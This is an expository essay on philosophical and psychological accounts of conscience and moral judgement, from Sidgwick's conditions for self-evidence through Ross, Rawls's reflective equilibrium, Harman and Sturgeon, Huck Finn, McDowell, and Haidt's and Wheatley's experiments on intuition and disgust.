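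### Four conditions for self-evidence

A proposition is self-evident if a person can know it is true just by understanding and considering it. Sidgwick proposes four conditions for deciding whether a proposition that seems self-evident really is:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions that the person accepts as self-evident.
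4. Other people who are equally competent to judge do not deny it.

Sidgwick includes the second condition because a strong feeling, like a habit, is "apt to transform itself into the semblance of an intuition". His example is etiquette. People see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, but they admit on reflection that custom decides what is polite. They also notice rules in other countries' morality that seem equally conventional, so they should suspect that their own morality contains some. Huck needed this advice, though he would have found it hard to apply to a rule that everyone around him treated as plain morality.

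The third condition matters because if two rules conflict, at least one needs qualifying, and the qualified rule may no longer seem self-evident. Under the fourth, the clerk cannot remain certain if someone denies what she affirms and she has no more reason to suspect a mistake in his thinking than in her own. Agreement is not enough by itself, since someone who accepts a rule only because everyone else does has not seen that it is true.

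These conditions come closer than anything in Hutcheson or Reid to the test Burnet had wanted, but they can only rule principles out. A false principle could meet all four if everyone made the same mistake. The fourth condition also depends on whose disagreement counts. A Roman father who thought all foreigners were barbarians might have found no one he considered competent who objected to abandoning infants.

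### The rule about promises

Sidgwick applies his conditions to the rule that people ought to keep their promises, which seems to him simpler and more definite than the other moral rules he has examined. The rule needs some refinement, but people would accept several refinements as soon as they heard them, just as people who cannot define a circle accept the definition when someone explains it. These refinements are that both parties must have understood the promise in the same sense, that the recipient can cancel it, and that it cannot override a definite earlier obligation.

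Sidgwick thinks conscientious people would disagree about other refinements. Suppose a farmer has promised to sell a field to his neighbour. The neighbour may have lied about why he wanted it, or threatened the farmer. The farmer may since have discovered that the sale will ruin him, or have come to believe that it will ruin the neighbour, who disagrees. Sidgwick thinks a majority might agree on some points about whether the promise still binds in such cases, but there would be no consensus. In an earlier chapter he finds clear agreement only about promises that meet a long list of requirements, including that there was no force or fraud, that keeping the promise will not do harm or demand a disproportionate sacrifice, and that circumstances have not materially changed.

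The rule therefore cannot meet the first and fourth conditions together, because people agree about it while it is vague and stop agreeing when someone makes it precise. It also does badly on the second condition, because confidence in it gives way on reflection to "hesitation and perplexity". Sidgwick adds that breaking a promise is wrong because someone was relying on it. Once people see this, he thinks, they will be inclined to say that the strength of the duty depends on how much harm the disappointment would do.

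Sidgwick thinks such rules may be perfectly adequate in ordinary circumstances and does not want people to give them up, but he thinks only a few more abstract principles are really self-evident. One is that treating two people differently requires some difference between them or their circumstances, beyond their being two people. Another is that a smaller good now is not preferable to a greater good later. A third is that nobody ought to prefer his own lesser good to the greater good of another. He finds the last two as evident as an axiom of mathematics, whereas "I ought to keep my promises" seems to him to need a reason. The clerk acts wrongly under the third principle if the customer will lose more than she gains, but she would have to work that out. Sidgwick admits that his principles are too abstract to settle particular duties directly.

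Sidgwick seems to apply the fourth condition more leniently to these principles than to promises. Many parents would deny that a stranger's slightly greater good ought to outweigh their child's, and he concedes that ordinary morality falls somewhat short of his principle. He explains that people generally do the most good by looking after those close to them. That gives a utilitarian a reason to approve of how parents behave, but the parents would still disagree with Sidgwick about the principle.

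Scholars dispute how much weight Sidgwick put on self-evidence. Skelton (2010) writes in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* that John Rawls thought Sidgwick defended utilitarianism only by showing that it fits common moral opinion better than its rivals, while Peter Singer thought Sidgwick relied on self-evident propositions.

### Prichard on asking for a proof

Sidgwick thought that the duty to keep promises needs a reason. H. A. Prichard, in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), replied that such duties neither need one nor could have one. Prichard, who taught at Oxford, thought that people start asking for proof when they find their duties irksome and wonder whether they are really duties. He argues that every answer philosophers have given them fails:

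- Some say that doing our duty will make us happy. That might make the clerk want to speak up, but it would not show that she ought to.
- Others say that the act will produce something good. But an "ought" can follow only from another "ought", and people who think they ought to pay a debt are not thinking of the comfort that the money will bring.
- Others say that the act is good in itself. But we call an act good in itself because of its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the person must already have thought the act was her duty. If the motive is a desire, such as affection, it cannot explain why she is obliged to act, because nobody can be obliged to do something purely from wanting to.

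In Prichard's view, people therefore recognise an obligation directly or not at all, though they may have to do some ordinary thinking first. A man may not see that it is wrong to tell a story until he realises that it will hurt someone in the room, or that he ought to give someone a present until he remembers their kindness to him. Once he has the facts, he sees the obligation as immediately as he sees that a three-sided figure must have three angles. On this account, the clerk works out that her silence will mislead a man who trusts her, and then sees directly that staying silent is wrong.

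This describes many moral judgements well, and it explains why people sometimes ask for reasons. If someone says only that she ought to give a man a present, it makes sense to ask why, because she has left out his kindness to her. But even if all the proofs fail, that would not show that people see their obligations directly. They might have no obligations, or they might justify their moral beliefs by how well the beliefs fit together. Locke's objection also applies to the comparison with geometry, since a person can understand what it means to return a kindness and still ask why he must. Prichard could often reply that such a person has missed some fact, but that reply would not work for the Romans, who knew what happened to infants left outdoors.

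Prichard said that when obligations conflict, people have to ask which is greater, and W. D. Ross developed that idea into a theory.

### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross (1877–1971), a Scottish philosopher who also taught at Oxford, thought that Sidgwick and Prichard were each partly right. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he calls a feature of an act a *prima facie duty* if it counts in favour of the act and would make the act an actual duty if nothing counted against it. The Latin phrase means "at first sight", which wrongly suggests that the duty is only apparent. Ross compares prima facie duties to forces acting on a body. Each force is real, but the body moves according to their combined effect.

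Ross lists duties to keep promises and tell the truth, to make up for wrongs we have done, to return kindnesses, to distribute benefits fairly, to do good, to improve ourselves and to avoid harming others. He thinks all of them are self-evident to anyone mature enough to consider them. A person first sees that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, then sees the same about others, and eventually grasps the general principle.

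This answers much of Sidgwick's objection about promises. If selling the field would ruin the farmer, perhaps he ought not to sell it, but his promise still gives him some reason to, so the exception does not refute the principle. The principle is also easier to agree on because it demands less. Ross's distinction helps less with a promise that the neighbour obtained by threats, since people may disagree about whether such a promise gives the farmer any reason to sell.

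Utilitarians can say that promises count only because breaking them does harm. Ross replies with an imaginary case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, with all other consequences equal. A utilitarian has to say it is right to break the promise, and Ross thinks this is far from self-evident. Most people would probably agree. But he is testing a principle by a judgement about a case, so he has to put some trust in the kind of judgement that Sidgwick found unstable. In his favour, the case is very simple and nobody judging it has anything to gain.

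### A conflict of duties

Suppose the clerk keeps quiet and sells the car. The next afternoon she hears that the customer is about to leave on a long drive with his children. He is not answering his phone, but she has just enough time to get to his house and warn him. However, she has promised to drive her brother to a job interview, and her brother will miss it if she goes to warn the customer.

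She first needs the facts, such as how likely the gearbox is to fail on the way. Then she can identify her prima facie duties. Her promise counts in favour of driving her brother. Her duties to make up for having misled the customer and to prevent the harm her silence may cause count in favour of warning him. According to Ross, she can be certain that each of these duties counts.

The clerk cannot be certain which side has more weight. Ross thinks some duties, such as keeping promises, are generally stringent, but he knows of no rule that ranks them all. For the rest, he quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. She has to consider the whole situation until one side seems more pressing. If she decides to warn the customer, she acts on an opinion that is at best probable and takes what Ross calls a moral risk.

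Her promise still matters after she has decided. Ross says that someone who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, though not shame, and ought to make it up to the person she let down. So the clerk may feel a pang about her brother as she drives to the customer's house, even if nothing is wrong with her conscience. The pang can be an accurate response to one feature of an act that is right on balance. She is misled only if she takes it as a verdict on the whole act.

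Ross concedes to people who doubt conscience that nobody knows what he ought to do on balance in a particular case, so Butler's plain, honest man has only an opinion. Ross also thinks that almost every act has something to be said for it and something against it. If so, people can rarely work out what to do from the principles they know for certain alone. This makes Locke's opposite consciences easier to explain, because two people might accept all the same principles and weigh them differently.

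He denies that such opinions are worthless. People are rarely certain what will be best for their health or finances either, and they still do better by thinking about it. But they can check those opinions later in a way that the clerk cannot check hers. Comparing her opinion to perception does not make it knowledge either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, Prichard came to believe that perceiving is not a form of knowing. Even without agreeing, Ross could think that a person who looks carefully may still be unsure what she has seen.

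### Freud's superego

Sigmund Freud (1856–1939), the founder of psychoanalysis, was more interested in what causes the pang of conscience. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), he argues that a small child at first considers bad whatever might make his parents stop loving him. Later the child takes their authority into his mind, where it forms the *superego*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the superego takes the form of conscience and controls a person's impulses by producing guilt and aggressiveness towards the self. Freud thinks much of this aggressiveness is anger that the child could not safely direct at his parents.

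Like Mill, Freud treats conscience as an internal sanction, but he thinks its strength has little to do with how badly a person has behaved. People feel guilty about forbidden wishes as well as deeds, since they cannot hide their wishes from themselves. A child with gentle parents may develop a harsh conscience. The most virtuous people reproach themselves most, and misfortune makes people feel more sinful. If Freud is right, the intensity of the clerk's pang is poor evidence of how wrong her silence is. But he supports these claims mainly with clinical impressions and examples from religious history, and saints may reproach themselves more because they notice faults that other people miss.

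Freud's account of where conscience comes from does not by itself discredit its prohibitions. Sidgwick had already argued that all beliefs have causes, so having a cause cannot be a reason to distrust a belief. A critic must show that the causes tend to produce *false* beliefs, as recent critics of intuition have tried to do. Sidgwick also saw no reason to trust a moral faculty more because people are born with it. On Freud's account, a person can learn from conscience only what their parents would have forbidden, so its value as a guide depends on how good the parents' rules were, as with any conscience shaped by education.

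### Ryle's puzzle

Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976), another Oxford philosopher, began his paper *Conscience and Moral Convictions* (1940) with a puzzle about language. The clerk can say that her conscience forbids her to hide the fault, but it would be absurd to say that it forbids her colleague to hide one. If conscience were a faculty for detecting right and wrong, it is hard to see why it would work only on its owner's acts.

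Ryle distinguishes two ways of holding a moral conviction. Someone holds it *academically* if he merely agrees with it and can repeat it. He holds it *operatively* if he is disposed to live by it, for example by resisting temptation and reproaching himself when he gives in. A person's conviction about honesty can lead her to act honestly, but it can affect a colleague's conduct only through what she says or does to him. Ryle concludes that having a conscience means holding moral convictions operatively, not having a separate faculty that supplies them. A person notices his conscience when a contrary inclination gets in the way.

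This explains the puzzle neatly, but the puzzle may show less than Ryle thought. People can confess only to their own crimes, but they may learn of other people's crimes in the same way as their own. Similarly, the clerk might use the same capacity to judge her own silence and her colleague's, and call it "conscience" only in her own case. Hutcheson's moral sense worked this way.

On Ryle's account, conscience gives the clerk no new information about right and wrong, but she may still learn something about herself from it. If she had always said that buyers should look after themselves, but then could not bring herself to hand over the contract, she would discover that she had never fully believed what she said.

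### Broad's three parts

C. D. Broad's 1940 paper on conscience combines what Freud and Ryle emphasised with something both neglected. He says that a person with a conscience, in the widest sense, has three dispositions. The cognitive disposition is to reflect on her own acts, motives and character and consider whether they are right or good. The emotional disposition is to feel remorse, guilt or approval towards herself because of the moral qualities she believes she or her acts have. The conative disposition, concerned with trying and wanting, is to seek to do what she believes is right, because it is right.

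Like Bonaventure's division, this analysis allows the parts to fail separately. In the remorseless people Coady imagines, the cognitive part would work without the emotional one. Ross's clerk, by contrast, may feel strongly and want to do right but still be unsure which duty is weightier.

Broad's definition allows the cognitive part of conscience to discover moral truths but does not guarantee that it does. The clerk would have a conscience whether she reached her verdict by intuition, by inference from a rule or by trusting a priest. The emotional part contributes less, because Broad describes moral emotions as responses to what a person already believes about herself. The pang would therefore come too late for the clerk to learn anything from it, as she could on Burnet's account. Broad makes this order part of his definition and gives no evidence for it.

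## 1951 to 1985: moral judgements as data for moral theory

### Rawls's procedure

Ross tested the utilitarian principle against a verdict on one imaginary promise, although he thought nobody could be certain what to do in a particular case. John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher, tried to say when such verdicts are good enough to count as evidence. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) he compares ethics with inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. Just as logicians look for rules that match the inferences careful people make, he thinks moral philosophers can look for principles that match careful people's verdicts on conflicts of interest.

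Rawls first defines a *competent judge* as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows what most people know about the world, and knows the facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind, and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She also has what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. This means she has experienced what the people involved want, or can imagine what it means to them, and considers each interest as carefully as if it were her own. Rawls does not require her to hold any particular moral principles, because he wants to use her verdicts to test principles. He also rejects the claim, made by many ideologies, that belonging to a particular race or class makes someone competent.

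A competent judge can still judge badly when she is frightened or has something to gain, so Rawls uses only her *considered judgements*. These have to meet seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
2. She does not stand to gain from her decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind.
4. She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
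5. She feels certain of her judgement.
6. Competent judges at other times and places reach the same judgement about similar cases.
7. She has not reached it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The seventh condition prevents circularity, since a verdict deduced from a principle cannot test that principle. The sixth deals with Sidgwick's complaint about unstable verdicts by excluding them. The second excludes many verdicts of conscience. For example, the clerk with the faulty car stands to earn a commission, so her verdict on her own silence would not count as evidence, though the verdicts of competent strangers might. The third excludes the switch and footbridge cases, which psychologists have since used heavily. The conditions are much stricter than those used to collect most datasets of moral judgements that researchers now use to train machines.

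The next step is to look for an *explication*, a set of principles that would lead any competent person applying them to the same verdicts, case by case. Rawls admits that nobody knows whether one exists. He proposes four tests of whether its principles are reasonable. First, they should reproduce the considered judgements of competent judges. Second, competent judges should come to accept them after open discussion. Third, they should help to settle questions that have so far proved difficult, such as how to justify punishment. Fourth, when a principle conflicts with some considered judgements, judges should feel on reflection that those judgements were mistaken. In Rawls's example, people who blame someone for a trait that he would have had whatever he chose often withdraw the blame when they notice that it breaks a rule they accept. Rawls adds that it is better still to find out what misled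 them, such as a false belief or a bias.

Rawls uses the Inquisition to illustrate his principles, one of which forbids denying one person's claim for the sake of another's unless there is evidence that the two claims conflict. Inquisitors thought that heretics endangered other people's salvation, but they had no evidence for this that met the standards of inductive logic, so the persecution was unjust. Kant had required the inquisitor to be certain that he was doing no wrong, which is impossible if sparing the heretic may also be wrong. Rawls avoids this difficulty by placing the burden of proof on the person who wants to interfere.

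Rawls says that the causes of considered judgements do not matter to his procedure. People might intuit moral qualities, or they might only be expressing emotions from their upbringing. If he is right, philosophers can use moral judgements as data without first deciding whether conscience is a source of knowledge. But he excludes judgements by people with something to gain because partiality distorts judgement, which is a claim about causes. If a bad upbringing also distorts judgement, that should matter too.

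### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave the name *reflective equilibrium* to the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and considered judgements to each other until they agree. He adapted the idea from Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that people justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and that they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up.

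The conditions on considered judgements were now looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the person must be able to decide well, want to do so, and be in circumstances that allow it. Rawls still discarded judgements that people make with hesitation, when upset, or with something to gain. But one person could now carry out the method without a panel of competent judges. Considered judgements could be general as well as particular, and they were not always intuitions, since they could rest on inference. Revising a judgement to fit a principle had been the last of four tests in 1951, but was now as much a part of the method as revising a principle to fit a judgement.

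Suppose a woman believes it is wrong to profit from another person's ignorance. This principle explains her verdict that the clerk should mention the gearbox. Then she hears about a student who recognised a valuable drawing on a market stall, paid the £20 asking price, and sold it for £2,000. She feels sure that the student did nothing wrong. But the student profited from the stallholder's ignorance, so the woman cannot keep both the principle and her verdict about the student.

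She could amend the principle so that profiting from someone's ignorance is wrong only when he is relying on you for the information. The car buyer relies on the clerk, but stallholders don't expect customers to value their stock. The new principle fits both verdicts, but people can rescue almost any principle by adding exceptions, so she tries it on another case. An old man is selling his belongings to pay for heating, and the student buys the same drawing from him at the same price. He isn't relying on the student either, yet this purchase seems wrong to her. She may decide that she approved of the first purchase only because she had pictured a prosperous dealer and admired the student's cleverness. If so, she can keep her original principle and give up her verdict about the stall.

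The method does not specify which she should choose. Harvard University's *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a course handout, lists three options: choosing arbitrarily, making the change that seems most plausible to her, or making the one that really is most plausible. An arbitrary choice would justify nothing, and she cannot directly know which change really is most plausible. In practice she has to go by what seems most plausible after considering as many cases and arguments as she can.

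Rawls distinguished a *narrow* equilibrium, in which a person makes only small corrections to the judgements she already has, from a *wide* one, in which she considers every plausible set of principles and the arguments for each. Nobody could consider them all, but trying to can change someone's views. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher Norman Daniels gives the example of people who think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. They may then notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently can still treat everyone equally over a whole life. Some people change their verdict as a result.

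### Whether coherence is enough

Critics objected that a person could bring her judgements into agreement without making any of them credible. Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* sets out the main objections. R. M. Hare, an Oxford utilitarian, accused Rawls of mistaking "a cosy unanimity" with his readers for truth. Hare thought people's moral opinions could test a theory about what people think they ought to do, but not a theory about what they ought to do. Peter Singer asked in 1974 why we should not assume that our judgements come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that groups once needed to survive. Later critics developed this suspicion using evolutionary theory. Richard Brandt wrote in 1979 that a firm moral conviction is in itself "no better than fiction", and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another.

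A simple calculation shows what is right about this objection. Suppose an act is as likely to be wrong as not, and three people judge it independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. If all three judge it wrong, the chance that it is wrong rises to about 77 per cent. If each of them is only guessing, it stays at 50. If two of them are repeating what the third told them, it rises only to 60. Agreement between judgements can therefore strengthen the evidence they provide only if the judgements are more reliable than guesses and do not all have the same source.

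Daniels replied in a 1979 paper that wide equilibrium requires judgements and principles to fit a person's *background theories* as well as each other. These theories are about such things as what persons are, what morality does for a society and how institutions work. They can support a principle in ways that her verdicts on cases cannot. An economist might argue, for example, that if students had to tell stallholders what their drawings were worth, few would bother to look for valuable ones, and more would end up in the rubbish. That is a reason to amend the principle about ignorance, and it does not depend on anyone's verdict about the student. Background theories may themselves contain moral judgements. Daniels required these to differ at least partly from the judgements that support the principles, because otherwise the theories would add no new support.

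Daniels also argued that the critics had no better starting point. Brandt wanted people to choose moral principles based on the desires that survive full exposure to facts and logic, but the society that shaped their moral judgements also shaped their desires. Hare thought that moral argument should start only from logic, facts and people's interests and end in moral agreement. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, doubts that anyone can reach moral conclusions without trusting some moral convictions. He points out that Singer himself relies on the conviction that five deaths are worse than one.

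These replies show that everyone has to start from convictions that might be mistaken, but they don't show that those convictions are reliable. Daniels requires a person to use different judgements to support her theories and her principles, but one upbringing may have produced them all. A Roman father's views about persons, families and infants may have fitted together very well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels suggests that it may be too early to demand an explanation of why moral judgements are reliable, since nobody has the usual kind of causal explanation for mathematics or logic either. But mathematicians who check one another's proofs nearly always come to agree, while moral philosophers agree much less. Such agreement is some evidence of reliability, even without an explanation.

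### Harman's cat and Sturgeon's reply

Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral judgements differ from scientific observations in what explains them. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her observation is that a proton left the trail, so the observation supports her theory. Harman then imagines someone who turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. He sees that this is wrong without working anything out. Harman says we can explain this judgement by what the children did and the moral outlook the man already had, without assuming that the act really was wrong. The judgement therefore does not seem to be evidence of a moral fact.

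Harman did not object to the passer-by's reliance on a moral outlook, since the physicist also needs a theory to recognise a proton from its trail. He thought mathematics differed from morality because physicists need mathematics to explain their observations. He allowed that moral facts might turn out to be natural facts of some kind, which could then explain things. If they are not, his argument implies that the clerk's pang is evidence about the sale and her upbringing, but not about whether her silence is wrong.

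Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) by asking what would have happened if the act had not been wrong. If one act is wrong and another is not, they must also differ in some other way that makes one of them wrong. So if the children had not been doing wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as washing the cat, and the passer-by would not have judged it wrong. The wrongness of what they actually did therefore seems relevant to explaining his judgement after all.

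Harman could ask us to imagine that the children burn the cat exactly as before but that this is not wrong. The passer-by would still judge it wrong. Sturgeon answers that we could equally imagine the same vapour trail without a proton, and the physicist would still think she had seen one. We rely on physics to work out what would really have happened without the proton. Sturgeon thinks we may rely on our moral beliefs in the same way to work out what would have happened if the act had not been wrong.

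This is a good reply to Harman, because it shows that his argument gives someone who already believes that cruelty is wrong no reason to doubt moral facts. But it does not help to identify reliable judgements, because unreliable ones can pass the same test. An inquisitor can say that if a heretic's teaching had not been damnable, it would have been a different teaching, and he would not have condemned it. He relies on his beliefs about damnation just as Sturgeon relies on his beliefs about cruelty. Sturgeon assumed that our moral beliefs are at least roughly right, which Brandt and Singer doubted.

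### Huckleberry Finn's sympathy

Huck Finn's guilt about helping Jim escape fits Harman's kind of explanation. Huck was doing nothing wrong, so only his upbringing can explain why he thought he was. It is less clear why he failed to act on the guilt. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) examines the episode. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Jim says that he will save up to buy his wife and children out of slavery, and will steal the children if he cannot buy them. Huck is horrified that Jim would steal from a man who has never done Huck any harm. He decides to go ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "light as a feather". As he paddles off, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth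 but cannot, so he says that the man is white, and thinks he has been weak.

Bennett reads Huck's sympathy for Jim as a feeling that merely moves Huck to act, not a judgement about what he ought to do. All the reasons Huck considers favour giving Jim up, including that Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed Huck. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. He argues that Himmler also felt sympathy, which showed in his nausea and stomach convulsions, but followed his principles instead.

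Bennett concludes that people should use their sympathies to check their principles. He does not think that sympathy should always win, since a mother may have to hand her terrified child to a doctor. But his advice fits poorly with his account of sympathy. If sympathy is only a push, like seasickness, it can make a principle hard to live by without giving any reason to think the principle wrong. Sympathy could give such a reason only if it responded to something the principle ignores.

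Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck's sympathy is a response of this kind. While travelling with Jim, Huck has noticed that Jim hopes, worries and jokes much as he does. He has come to see Jim as a person, although he has never concluded that nobody should own him. When Huck finds he cannot give Jim up, he is responding to the fact that makes it wrong to do so. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit for this even though he believes he is acting badly.

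The two readings differ on what Huck would have done in other cases. If he was moved only by affection, he would probably have protected Jim even if Jim had been a murderer, and he might have given up a slave he did not know. If he was responding to Jim's humanity, he should have hesitated to give up a stranger too. The novel provides some evidence for each reading. Huck later pities two swindlers when a mob tars and feathers them, although they have betrayed Jim. But when he invents a story about a steamboat accident, he says that it hurt nobody and then mentions that it killed a black man. He is pretending to be someone else, so he may only be saying what his listener expects. The readings may also overlap, because Huck's affection for Jim may have helped him notice that Jim was a person like himself.

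If Arpaly is right, Huck's feelings were sensitive to a moral reason that his principles left out. That supports the idea behind the source view, that a feeling can carry moral information a person has not reached by other means. But Huck gains no moral knowledge from the feeling, because he does not believe what he could have learned from it. He also sees the feeling as weakness and his guilt as conscience.

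Huck's case also casts doubt on the rule that people should be calm when they make considered judgements. Huck was miserable with guilt until he decided to give Jim up, and upset again when he found that he could not. In between he was calm, and sure that giving Jim up was right. The handout from Harvard University similarly suggests that outrage might be a better guide to serious wrongs than calm is. Rawls could reply that Huck was not a competent judge even when calm, because he was not considering Jim's interest in freedom as if it were his own.

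### McDowell on virtue as perception

Huck's feelings conflict with his beliefs about what he ought to do. John McDowell describes a person without this conflict in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argues that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her. For example, she may notice that a joke has hurt a guest who is laughing along with everyone else, and see that she must change the subject. McDowell counts this sensitivity as knowledge, and thinks it explains her actions without a separate desire to be kind.

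Someone who notices that the guest is hurt but carries on with the joke is in the second clerk's position, and on McDowell's view lacks some of the kind person's knowledge. The kind person no longer sees the pleasure of finishing the joke as a reason at all, and anyone still tempted by it has a less clear view of what matters. McDowell's view is close to Wang Yangming's view of knowing and acting.

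A harder case for McDowell would be a kind nurse who becomes depressed. She can still tell which patients need comforting, and explain why, as accurately as before, but she feels no inclination to go to them. McDowell has to say that she has lost some of her knowledge, although nothing she says about her patients shows it. It seems simpler to say that she has lost only her motivation.

McDowell also denies that kind people reach their judgements by applying principles. Like Aristotle, he thinks that no list of rules could capture everything a virtuous person would judge in new situations. If he is right, a virtuous person's knowledge cannot take the form of a major premise in a syllogism like Philip the Chancellor's, and Rawls will not find principles that reproduce all considered judgements. McDowell supports this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. Even someone who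 continues the series 2, 4, 6 depends on finding the same next step natural that other people do, and no formula in her mind can guarantee that she will. But this is true of every rule, including rules of arithmetic that people can state precisely, so it does not show that rules of kindness cannot be stated.

McDowell's account of values in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985) suggests an answer to Harman. He partly accepts Hume's comparison of virtue with colour, because he thinks we cannot understand either without mentioning how people respond to it. But a red object merely causes people to see red, whereas virtue *merits* approval. In this respect McDowell compares virtue with danger. A physiologist might explain a walker's fear of a bull entirely by what happened in her eyes and nerves, but this would not show that her fear made sense, which depends on whether the bull was something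 to be afraid of. Likewise, to make sense of the passer-by's horror at the burning cat, we may have to say that the act merited horror.

On this account, horror can be a response to a moral fact and also move the passer-by to stop the children. But the account does not provide the independent test that Burnet wanted. People can check whether a bull merits fear by finding out how many walkers it has injured. To check whether an act merits horror, they have to use their moral sensibility again, as Hutcheson's compassionate man did, and an inquisitor horrified by heresy can do the same.

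## 1995 to 2026: does feeling produce moral judgement or only move us to act?

Burnet thought that people judge an act by reason and then feel pleasure or displeasure at it. Hutcheson thought that they judge by the feeling itself. Neither man could test this, nor could the philosophers who later disagreed about Huck's sympathy. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tried to test it in two ways. They induce a feeling in people and see whether it changes their moral judgements, or they find people who seem to lack moral feelings and see whether they can still tell right from wrong.

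### Haidt's model

For much of the late twentieth century, moral psychologists mainly studied how people reason about morality. Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading figure in the field, gave feeling only a small part in moral judgement. *The emotional dog and its rational tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposed a *social intuitionist model*, in which a person who hears about an act usually judges it by intuition, which Haidt describes as a quick, automatic evaluation. If somebody asks her to defend her judgement, she looks for reasons, but they had no part in producing it.

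Haidt calls the model social because he thinks people's reasons affect others more than themselves. The clerk's arguments may give a colleague a new intuition about selling faulty cars, or the colleague may change her mind just because someone she likes disapproves. Haidt also accepts that people can reason their way to a judgement, or reach a new intuition by imagining another person's position, but thinks both are uncommon.

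Jonathan Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong, and mention the danger of inbreeding or emotional harm. When an interviewer reminds them that the story excludes both, many still say it was wrong but admit that they cannot explain why.

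This suggests that the reasons people give are often not what led them to their judgement, but it doesn't show that they judged without any reason. They may have had a reason they couldn't state, just as a native speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Readers may also reasonably doubt that siblings could do this without risk, even if the story says so.

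Haidt's model is a theory of what causes moral judgements, so it leaves open whether they are true. If people apply principles unconsciously, it does not conflict with the application view. Whether it conflicts with the motive view depends on what an intuition is. In 2001 Haidt included moral emotions among the intuitions that cause judgements, but he later said he was contrasting two kinds of cognition, not emotion with reason. If an intuition can be an unemotional snap judgement, the feeling could still come after it.

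### Feeling as a consequence

Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009), in *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, argued that the evidence was too weak to show that people need emotion to make moral judgements. They thought judgements come from our ability to work out who caused what and with what intention, and that emotion often follows. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* cites them for a modern version of the motive view, the possibility that emotion contributes nothing to the judgement itself but motivates what people do next.

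Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, report that sceptics about emotion rely on the point that moral judgement requires people to represent agents and their intentions. In an invented example, a woman is furious when she sees a man knock a stranger to the pavement, but her anger disappears when she notices the van that would have hit the stranger. Her anger depended on what she thought the man was doing, so she must have worked that out first.

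The point is correct, but it does not show that moral judgement comes before feeling, as the motive view requires. Someone can understand that a man pushed another person on purpose without yet judging that he did wrong. Hutcheson himself thought that a belief about someone's motive comes before approval, and that the moral sense then responds to that belief. To test whether a feeling contributes to the judgement, an experimenter has to change the feeling without changing what the person believes about the act.

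### Hypnotic disgust

Disgust is better than anger for testing whether feeling produces moral judgement. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that anger usually involves the thought that someone has done something wrong, so an experimenter who makes people angry may also be giving them a moral judgement. A rotting carcass can disgust people without making them think that anyone is to blame.

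Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 people selected because they were easy to hypnotise. Participants were told that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and that they would not remember this instruction. The word was "take" for some groups and "often" for the others. Participants then read six stories about acts such as shoplifting, bribery and sex between second cousins. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one containing each word. For example, a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed".

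The researchers analysed the answers of the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100 for moral wrongness, they rated the stories 73.9 on average when the disgust word was present and 64.7 when it was not. The hypnosis seems to have worked, because when assistants later asked everyone, "Would you like to take a cookie?", those whose disgust word was "take" took about half as many cookies as the others.

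The effect varied between stories. The word added 24 points to the story about the cousins, but only about 2 to a story about stealing library books and nothing to one about a man who ate his dead dog. In a second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, the average rose only from 69.6 to 73.4. The difference was significant on one statistical test but not on another.

The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student representative, chooses discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. People gave him an average of 2.7 for wrongness when the story didn't contain the disgust word, and 14.0 when it did. Some invented reasons. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something", and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob".

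These comments fit Haidt's account of reasoning very well. But an average of 14 is close to the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale, so most of these people cannot have condemned Dan severely. The result is better evidence that a feeling can nudge a judgement than that it can produce one from nothing.

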